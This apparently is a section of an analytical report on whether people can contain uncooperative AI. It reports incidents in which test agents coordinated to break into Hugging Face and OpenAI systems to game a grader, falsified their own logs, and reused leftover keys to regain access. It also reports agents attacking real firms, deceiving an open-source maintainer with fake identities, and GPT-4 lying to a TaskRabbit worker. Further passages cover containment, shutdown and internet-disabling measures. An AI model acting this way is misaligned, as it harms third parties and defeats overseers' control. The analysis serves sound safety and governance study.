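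The agents divided up the work. One took over the notes of an agent with the same task and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with it. Agents could veto a plan or ask others to leave shared equipment alone. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

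The agents also made mistakes. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another asked for its files to be left alone, then found that somebody had changed them. Khatua and colleagues saw similar failures in pairs of programming agents, most of which did not finish the job. The attack on Hugging Face could continue despite such failures because once one agent discovered something, all of them could use it. When an agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of the board's active agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

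Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. This is a judgement, because nobody ran a single agent for comparison. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to read the records, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The scale of the communication is less open to doubt because the messages survive.

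In the end, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of its code. This was far from a lasting catastrophe, but the agents had defeated the security of two technology companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems cannot combine their power effectively.

### Shared intention, common training or a common task

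Much of what the agents did fits Bratman's account of shared intention. They helped each other, adjusted their plans when they conflicted, and posted on a board they could all read. One exchange even resembles Gilbert's joint commitment. An agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off. Another agent told it, "please honor commit", and the first agent apparently ran the experiment.

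Common training could also explain this behaviour. About 95 percent of the attackers ran a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI had trained it while the earlier message board was in use, so it may have learned to look for one. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour was not unique to one model, though OpenAI made both.

The agents also faced a common obstacle. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given one of these. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely because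 they hoped to find clues about how to fool the grader.

No such grader existed. Any of them could have submitted the flag and received full marks, without attacking anyone.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues later found that most were more interested in the grader. They had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent, though the investigators say the two were often hard to tell apart. They did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

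Only 25 of the 100 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. A common task therefore seems to explain why most of them joined, but it doesn't explain as well why agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. In Yadav and colleagues' simulated workplace, some models withheld information even though they would have lost nothing by sharing it. OpenAI's training in collaboration may explain the difference. Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to help the group, but many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances of succeeding.

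Researchers could test whether training or the task was mainly responsible for the behaviour by giving impossible tasks to models from several companies and solvable tasks to OpenAI's research model. If it was training, developers might be able to train the behaviour away. If it was the task, agents from rival companies might work together whenever they met the same obstacle.

The incident also offers little support for Hanson's hope that AI systems will keep each other in check. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did. However, Hanson was thinking of competing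 systems with different owners, and nearly all these agents were copies of one model.

### When many of the agents stopped at once

The laboratory experiments never removed agents from a group during a task, but this happened by chance in the early hours of 12 July. A large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them. This was probably not an attempt to stop the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

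Activity on the board fell sharply. Losing the coordinators probably contributed, but the attack had also revealed nothing useful about the grader. When Hugging Face revoked the remaining agents' access the next day, some assumed this was a technical fault and waited for the service to recover.

This gives some support to the limited-threat claim, but the group's work outlasted many of its members. On 13 July, the remaining agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's software service. On 19 July, agents running a different model found digital keys that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used them to regain that access. Similarly, after OpenAI's staff erased the first message board on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of the service, agents built a new one two days later.

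OpenAI therefore had to stop the agents and remove what they had left behind. On 20 July, its staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, they believed they had shut down everything that used the research model or closely related models, but on 29 July they had to shut down a version they had overlooked. This should be about the easiest form of containment, since OpenAI was searching its own computers for a model that nobody else had.

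### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, staff investigating an alert traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the service. They repaired the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or realise how significant the communication between agents was.

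People at OpenAI had noticed the problem and correctly identified its source, but did not see how serious it was. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, which probably made the alerts easy to explain away. This counts against the premise that people will notice, agree and act in time. OpenAI could have stopped the test without persuading a rival company or a foreign government. The pauses in training and the political response came only after the attack.

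### Break-ins that the victims missed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

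In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. Each time, it recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers in about an hour before the package registry's security systems removed it. It had reasoned that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

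Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the research model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after working out where it was. The research model's decision to stop is welcome, but we can learn little about containment from it, because nobody made the model stop.

Anthropic reports no communication between the runs. The four Opus 4.7 runs still converged on the same company, as one might expect of copies facing the same situation. They did not divide up the work, so together they probably achieved little more than one run could have alone.

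The earliest incidents took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

### The maintainer who refused malicious code

AISI's incident happened while Anthropic was conducting its review. AISI was testing seven models on two simulated computer networks, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in one sustained effort.

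That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

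Neither needed to know that an AI was behind the accounts, because ordinary caution was enough. But AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent can also approach many projects and needs only one maintainer to make a mistake. If each of 100 maintainers independently had a 99 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse would be only about 37 percent.

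AISI doesn't know how much the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It also found that some instructions had misled agents into believing they could not solve the task within its limits. Faulty instructions explain only part of the behavior, because agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Some of the agents cooperated. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to use accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts. Nearly all the unsanctioned actions in these tests came from an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's training probably doesn't fully explain such behaviour.

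### How long detection and attribution took

| Where the agents acted | When it began | Who noticed | Time until somebody noticed | Further time until they found the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | About two days | About a week |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | April for the earliest | Anthropic | About three months for the earliest | None, as Anthropic was reading its own records |
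| An open-source project and other targets in AISI's tests | 25 July | AISI | About three days | Less than an hour |

Hugging Face was the only victim known to have detected a successful break-in by itself, and its staff defeated the attacking AI with the help of other AI systems, as people had in the contest with KataGo. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and the staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but safety filters blocked their requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

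Developers could identify the source much more easily, but only once they looked. Anthropic needed a day to find incidents that had been in its records for up to three months. AISI ran the agents, monitored the network they used and could stop them. It ended every run within an hour of its alert. The alert came from a general security system, because AISI had no system for watching the tests as they ran. AISI was one of two testing organisations to disclose such cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

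Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer both protected themselves without knowing who was attacking them. But a victim can usually defend only its own systems. OpenAI's tests continued for a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out, and other agents attacked OpenAI's infrastructure during that week.

The way news of the incidents spread gives more support to the limited-threat claim. Hugging Face published its account within days, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Anthropic began its review two days after that and urged other developers to do the same. Disclosure resembles a best-shot task because one organisation's warning can help all the others.

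Early disclosures can still be incomplete. OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

### Incidents that nobody has found

Three break-ins are too few to show how often victims notice, but two went undetected, which suggests there may be others. Anthropic found its cases because it had kept records of the runs. If somebody else ran a stolen copy of a model, its developer would have no such records.

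About 7 percent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied falsified part of the record of their own actions. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of ways to fool an imaginary grader, but they cannot rule out subtler falsifications.

All the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI took place in training or testing. OpenAI and Anthropic say the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. That is plausible, but people use those products on a far larger scale, so even a low failure rate could produce more incidents.

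Nobody has shown that any of these agents wanted lasting power. They were trying to complete narrow tasks, though 66 of the 100 Hugging Face attackers gave obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure as a reason. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to get past automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid human attention. People might need much longer than two days to notice an AI that was trying to hide.

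## How governments and companies prepare and respond together

OpenAI could shut down the agents in the July incident without anyone else's agreement because they were running on its own computers. If an AI spread to other people's machines in several countries, governments and companies would have to agree on what had happened and what to do about it. They have not yet had to do this for an AI, but they have rehearsed it, written plans for it and cooperated against simpler self-spreading software.

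### A cyberattack with no known author

RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, ran a crisis exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times in 2025, with different players each time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Every player in the fourth run had worked in government, but only one player in the third run had.

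Each exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and the players had no information about their motives.

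In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | What the players wanted to do | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

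The United States could hardly send forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation on network security. Suppose the president's advisers think AI agents are 70 percent likely to be responsible for an attack and China 30 percent. Asking China for help would carry a 30 percent chance of showing US defences to the attacker, while mobilising against China would carry a 70 percent chance of driving away the partner the president most needs. He could wait for better evidence, but the agents would keep spreading.

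If an uncooperative AI could plant evidence that made the United States and China suspect each other, it would not have to defeat them together. It would not need human helpers either, since two governments acting sensibly on false information would stop cooperating on their own.

The players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, because they did not know which systems were most vulnerable, private companies owned many of them, and some manufacturers were abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications networks needed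 to organise a response. In two runs, the groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI agent. This is weak evidence that people would lose, because in the scenario the agents had already spread around the world before anyone could act against them. The scenario also made the response easier in one way, since the players learned for certain who was responsible after a week. Finding the source of the Hugging Face attack took about as long, but that depended partly on luck and on the cooperation of an American developer that had kept records.

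The exercise gives better evidence about preparation. People with long government experience asked for a response plan, faster attribution and a back channel to China, and said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities that a plan would need. The setting was friendlier than a real crisis would be, because no player represented an AI company that stood to lose money from a shutdown, or a Chinese government with its own suspicions.

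### What one country could do alone

Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, has also examined what the United States could do if an AI had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he considers three measures that one country might carry out at short notice with global effect.

| Measure | Main obstacle | Likely harm to people |
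|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Buildings shield computers, and a global effect would probably take hundreds of nuclear explosions | Severe damage to power grids and a risk of nuclear war |
| Internet shutdown | The internet has too many alternative routes, many of them outside US control | Disruption of finance, public safety and the response to the AI |
| Specialised AI | The idea is untested, and an AI strong enough to win might be hard to control | A second AI that people cannot control |

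A nuclear explosion in space can produce an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden voltages in wires on the ground. At its strongest the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and could destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. One explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. The atmosphere would need time to recover between them, and it is not known how long. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the first explosions for the start of a war.

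The pulse might still hurt the AI by damaging the power grid. But people would lose electricity too, and an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover sooner than they did.

Shutting down the internet would be difficult because it has no central switch. One method would be to get the companies that run its backbone to stop announcing the routes by which data reach their networks. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad. Another method is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. This is more practical because nine of the twelve organisations that run the system's 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, stored copies of its records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use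 the numerical addresses directly.

The remaining method is to disconnect cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites and private connections would carry some of the rest. Even a successful shutdown would only slow the AI's spread or interfere with its coordination. People would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise the search without the internet.

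Vermeer thinks specialised AI might have a better chance, though he calls the idea highly speculative. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. People could give a hunter/killer AI whole data centres to run on, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered devices. But restrictions that kept the hunter/killer AI under human control might also make it too weak to win. The Go researchers and Hugging Face's staff also needed AI to defeat AI, but neither had to release a self-spreading system.

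Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so preventing such a crisis is imperative. This weakens the limited-threat claim less than it seems to, because he considers only what one government could do alone, in a hurry, against an AI that is already everywhere and can survive without human maintainers. Richards and colleagues would say that such an AI could exist only after machines had taken over much of the economy. Vermeer also leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and says that countries and companies could respond in more ways if they planned together beforehand. His paper therefore strengthens the case for human coordination but doesn't show that it would succeed.

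### Deciding when to pull the plug

In July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Somani, Friedman and colleagues warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommended that developers rehearse how to pass warnings up to senior staff, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory.

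OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its hacking test continue suggests why thresholds matter. If a rule had already required staff to stop a test when agents communicated without authorisation, they would not have had to judge how serious the message board was.

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University proposes a more detailed system in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). It covers cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly, and divides them into accidents and conflicts with an adversary. In an accident, no AI is trying to escape human control. For example, many agents might compete for electricity or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before anyone can step in. In a conflict, an AI deliberately undermines control and adapts to what people do.

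For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices collapse or shut down a nuclear reactor when it leaves safe limits. Against an adversary, he recommends increasingly drastic steps. Someone with the appropriate authority would approve each step and keep it in place until people had verified that the threat was gone.

| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary | Who would decide |
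|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic kill switches and limits within a facility | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system | The developer or operator |
| Class 1 | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems and parts of the network | Denying the AI networks and computing power, with international help | National authorities |
| Class 2 | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production | The highest political authority |

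Circuit breakers make coordination easier because people can agree on them before an emergency, when nobody knows whose business will suffer. They also act faster than a committee. But false alarms are expensive, so Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures. An adversary could also learn to stay just below the threshold, or set off so many false alarms that operators switched the circuit breakers off.

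The proposal has the same difficulty as the RAND exercise, because the right response depends on what caused the incident. A group of agents that coordinates by accident may look much like one that is plotting. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and accepts that this is a serious limitation. Whether the agents are plotting may matter less for containment than he suggests, because people can cut off communication between them in either case.

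A leader deciding whether to order a shutdown has to weigh its cost against the danger. Suppose the shutdown costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, if the threat is real and the shutdown works. If it works with probability $w$, it is worthwhile on average when the probability $p$ that the threat is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{wL}$$

If a shutdown costs $100 billion and is certain to stop an AI that would otherwise cause $1 trillion of damage, the leader should order it whenever the threat is more than 10 percent likely to be real. If the shutdown has only a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Vermeer's doubts about the available tools are therefore also a reason for leaders to hesitate.

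Preparation lowers the threshold for ordering a shutdown. If emergency power and food supplies reduced the cost of the shutdown to $20 billion, the leader in the example could act on a 2 percent chance, or 4 percent if the shutdown had an even chance of working. Gruetzemacher similarly argues for what he calls resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand both an AI and the effort to contain it. He suggests requiring robots to get regular permission from hardware under human control, and equipping power stations with a physical shutoff that no cyberattack can override. He also wants governments to protect supplies of food and medicine.

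These preparations need much less international agreement than a ban on dangerous AI. A country that stores food and protects its power stations gets most of the benefit itself, even if its neighbours do nothing. Defenders of the limited-threat claim have good reason to emphasise such preparations, but governments have often failed to prepare for other disasters when it was just as much in their own interest.

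### After the shutdown

People also need to know when they can safely turn the network back on. If copies of the AI survive, restoring the network could restart the crisis with an AI that has learned from its first attempt. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the AI when people begin to relax their precautions. This is speculative, but agents at OpenAI did something much simpler in July, when they used digital keys that earlier agents had left behind.

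He suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. Replacing the affected computers and network equipment would make it almost certain that no copy of the AI survived, but he thinks people are unlikely to accept the cost. Every week spent checking would prolong the damage from the shutdown, and a company losing money would want to reconnect before its competitors did. Reconnection could then become a weakest-link task, because one careless operator might release a surviving copy.

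In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it without an AI gaining it. On this definition, a government that stops an AI by shutting down the power grid must also be able to get electricity back to hospitals and food back to shops before it has regained control.

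The largest omission in Gruetzemacher's framework, which he acknowledges, is international coordination. If an AI had spread widely across borders, no country could deal with it alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. There is at least one encouraging precedent for cooperation against software that spreads across borders.

### How rivals contained the Conficker worm

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It appeared in 2008 and infected Windows machines whose owners had not installed a recent security update. It also disabled antivirus protection and Windows updates, which left the machines open to further attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*. Infected computers contacted internet domains for instructions, so the worm's author could control a large network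 of other people's machines through those domains.

In 2009, about two dozen technology and security companies joined with universities and other institutions to form the Conficker Working Group. Its members included Microsoft and antivirus companies that normally compete for customers. The group registered or blocked the Conficker worm's domains before its author could use them, according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*. It relied on the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the domain name system, and on the registries that manage domain endings, such as those for individual countries.

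Conficker's author responded with new versions of the malware. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that one version, identified in early 2009, used domains more aggressively and let infected computers communicate directly with each other. It reached nearly a million machines that already had an older version. Another version became active on infected machines in April.

In its own review, summarised in iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group said its biggest success was keeping the worm's author from gaining control of the network. Its biggest failure was that it never cleaned the infected computers. It also failed to identify the author, although Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward. Long afterwards, Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's materials, still listed daily traces of the worm in more than 12,000 networks.

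Conficker is a good example of containment without deletion. The group responding to it made the infection much less useful to its author by controlling the domains the worm contacted, so it did not have to persuade millions of owners to clean their computers. Blocking the domains still depended partly on every registry doing its job, because a registry that missed one might have given the author a way to control infected computers. ICANN's review describes trust between the security and domain communities as critical, and the two communities had to maintain that trust for months.

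Cooperation also cost the companies unusually little, because none of them sold Conficker or depended on it, and blocking an unused domain was cheap. To contain a widely used AI, companies might have to withdraw their most profitable product and ask customers to do without it. The ten companies renting computers to a rogue AI would find withdrawing a product much harder than registering domains.

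Conficker was also much less adaptable than a capable AI could be. When the group blocked the worm's way of communicating, it could not invent another, so its author had to write and distribute a new version. A capable AI could plan for itself on each machine where it ran. If people blocked its domains, it could try another service or write to a registry employee under a false name. Even Conficker's author, presumably working at human speed, made the group's strategy much less effective within months.

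The most capable AI models would be harder to hide than the Conficker worm, because they need powerful and expensive hardware, while Conficker could run on almost any Windows computer. People might be able to monitor a few thousand data centres more effectively than millions of homes and offices, if the owners cooperated and smaller models that can run elsewhere did not become dangerous.

### What a joint halt would require

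Because dangerous AI systems need powerful hardware, governments could also, at least in principle, stop them before anyone has to contain them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), by researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what a coordinated halt would require. Its proposals focus on chips, because only a few dozen highly advanced factories make the kind that large AI systems need.

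Some of the necessary methods already exist, but others do not yet have even a working prototype.

| Purpose | Methods with no technological hurdle | Methods that are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments and inspect data centres | Build chips that report their own location |
| Control production | Shut down factories in a way that other countries can verify | Confirm that new chips contain working control features |
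| Control use | Monitor or restrict whole data centres | Monitor particular uses through chips or software |
| Limit the spread of models | Restrict the release of their weights | Make models that run only on approved hardware |

Governments could verify a halt in chip production relatively easily, by using satellite images and electricity consumption to see whether factories were operating. But existing chips could still train and run AI systems. To permit harmless uses while banning dangerous ones, inspectors would have to know what those chips were doing, and the technology for that is less advanced. Barnett and colleagues say that most of the plans they examine rely on some methods that are not ready, and that tracking chips will become harder if governments delay.

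The right-hand column matters most for agreement between rivals. Two governments that distrust each other might accept a ban if each could see that the other was obeying it. If they can only exchange promises, each has to worry that the other will keep working in secret and gain an advantage. Goldstein describes the same problem in bargaining between people and AI, but governments can punish each other in ways that might not work against an AI, such as restricting trade.

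A halt also wouldn't contain systems that developers had already trained. If such a system was dangerous, governments would have to limit where people could run it as well as restrict the training of new systems. If its weights had leaked, governments might have to monitor privately owned computers, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting data centres.

### Restraint and diplomacy after the July attack

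The developers that paused training in the summer of 2026 did not need an international treaty to do so, but each could commit only itself. A pause gives a developer time to repair its safeguards, but the developer loses ground if a competitor continues training a similar system. Outsiders cannot easily check that a company has stopped everything it promised to stop unless they have access to its computers or records.

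The main agreement between governments came in late September, about eleven weeks after agents entered Hugging Face's systems. President Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two sides had already discussed AI during economic talks earlier that month, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

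US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US-China talks on AI could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's foreign ministry welcomed the talks but also called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

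The White House announcement gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each country would have to disclose, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying that the United States had established the dialogue. But he said the two countries were still setting up the channel, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

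| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they undertake to do | What an outsider could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's own pause | One company | Stop some of its own work | Little without access to its computers or records |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Discuss the risks and benefits of AI | Whether the meetings take place |
| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Warn each other about serious incidents | Little, unless the incident becomes known in another way |

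This was arguably successful coordination. Two rival governments agreed to create a channel much like the back channel that players in every run of the RAND exercise had wanted. It could help with attribution. If agents attacked both countries and Beijing quickly shared evidence that it had lost control of its own systems too, Washington would have less reason to prepare for war. Neither government has to give up any AI research to take part, and both gain if the channel prevents a war that neither wants. Eleven weeks is also fast for diplomacy between these two countries.

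But the agreement's modest demands are also a reason to doubt it, since neither country has to stop developing anything. InfoCom points out that Trump has made prevailing over China the priority in AI, so the two governments agreed to discuss a technology while competing over it. Either government might prefer not to disclose an accident caused by its own developer, or might suspect that a warning from the other was a trick. A channel between two countries would also do little about copies of an AI in a third country.

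The July attack may not have caused the agreement, which Washington and Beijing announced as part of a wider package on trade and investment. They might have agreed to talk about AI without any attack, or agreed to much more after a worse one. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments give some reason to doubt the second possibility, because even a worse attack might leave the two governments unsure where the dangerous threshold lies.

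Eleven weeks is also a long time compared with the incidents themselves. The agents spent about two days in Hugging Face's systems, and the players in RAND's scenario had one week between an unexplained attack and a worldwide emergency. Months of diplomacy can prepare people for such a crisis, but cannot replace the decisions they have to make within hours.

The evidence therefore gives more reason to expect that rivals will talk than that they will restrain themselves or respond in time. American and Chinese officials could test whether they would respond in time by playing the Robot Insurgency scenario from separate rooms, with the new channel as their only link. If the organisers gave each side false evidence that the other was responsible, the officials would learn how much they would rely on a rival's warning.

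## People who misuse an AI or help it

A warning channel between two governments helps only if the people who control AI systems want to contain them. Some people may prefer to use a dangerous system or keep it running, so the limited-threat claim depends on its fourth premise, that few people will misuse an AI or help it.

An AI that lacks a body, money and shared intentions could gain the use of all three through people who help it. A person can carry a hard drive out of a building for it, or open a bank account and pass on the password if it can't open one itself. Several people who agree to help it also share an intention with each other, even if the AI shares none with them.

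In 2023, OpenAI reported a small example from a safety test of its model GPT-4. The model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had helped set this up, but the worker did not need to share any of the model's aims, or even know that it was a model, to help it.

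Someone who misuses an AI gives it a harmful goal, whereas someone who helps an uncooperative AI serves a goal it already has. The AI can be equally hard to contain in both cases. A stolen model that a gang runs on its own computers is an uncooperative AI even if it obeys the gang perfectly, because its developer's objections have no effect.

### Who might help, and why

Deliberate attackers want to use AI for spying, theft or violence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used the company's Claude models to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

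Political leaders may want to use an AI to keep or extend their power. Anthropic found people using Claude to build systems that identify and monitor dissidents. A government that relies on such a system has a reason to resist limits on it.

Other people help because somebody has deceived or paid them. Thousands of researchers worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Anthropic notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An AI that hired contractors through a front company could hide the purpose of their work in the same way. People who allied with the AI Cicero in the board game Diplomacy did not know they were helping a machine.

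Rivals may leave a dangerous system running because they expect others to suffer more from it. Hernán Cortés's local allies likewise helped him against the Aztecs for reasons of their own. There is no clear case yet of a company or government knowingly protecting an uncooperative AI from a competitor's attempt to stop it. But businesses already profit from getting round restrictions. Anthropic found a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

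Finally, some people might favour the AI's interests over humanity's. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. He did not propose helping an AI attack people, and most who share his view would presumably oppose a violent takeover. But someone who regarded an AI as a worthy successor, or believed that it could suffer, might refuse to delete it.

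### The odds that nobody helps

Suppose $n$ people are in a position to help an AI, and each independently does so with probability $p$. The chance that all of them refuse is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one helps}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If 100 people, like the open-source maintainers in the earlier example, each independently have a 1 percent chance of helping, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

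| Chance that each person helps | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent | Over 99.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | Over 99.9 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

Somebody may therefore be likely to help an AI even if few people would. An AI that can talk to many people at once can also increase $n$. If only one person in 10,000 would agree to help, an AI that approached 10,000 people would have a 63 percent chance of finding a helper.

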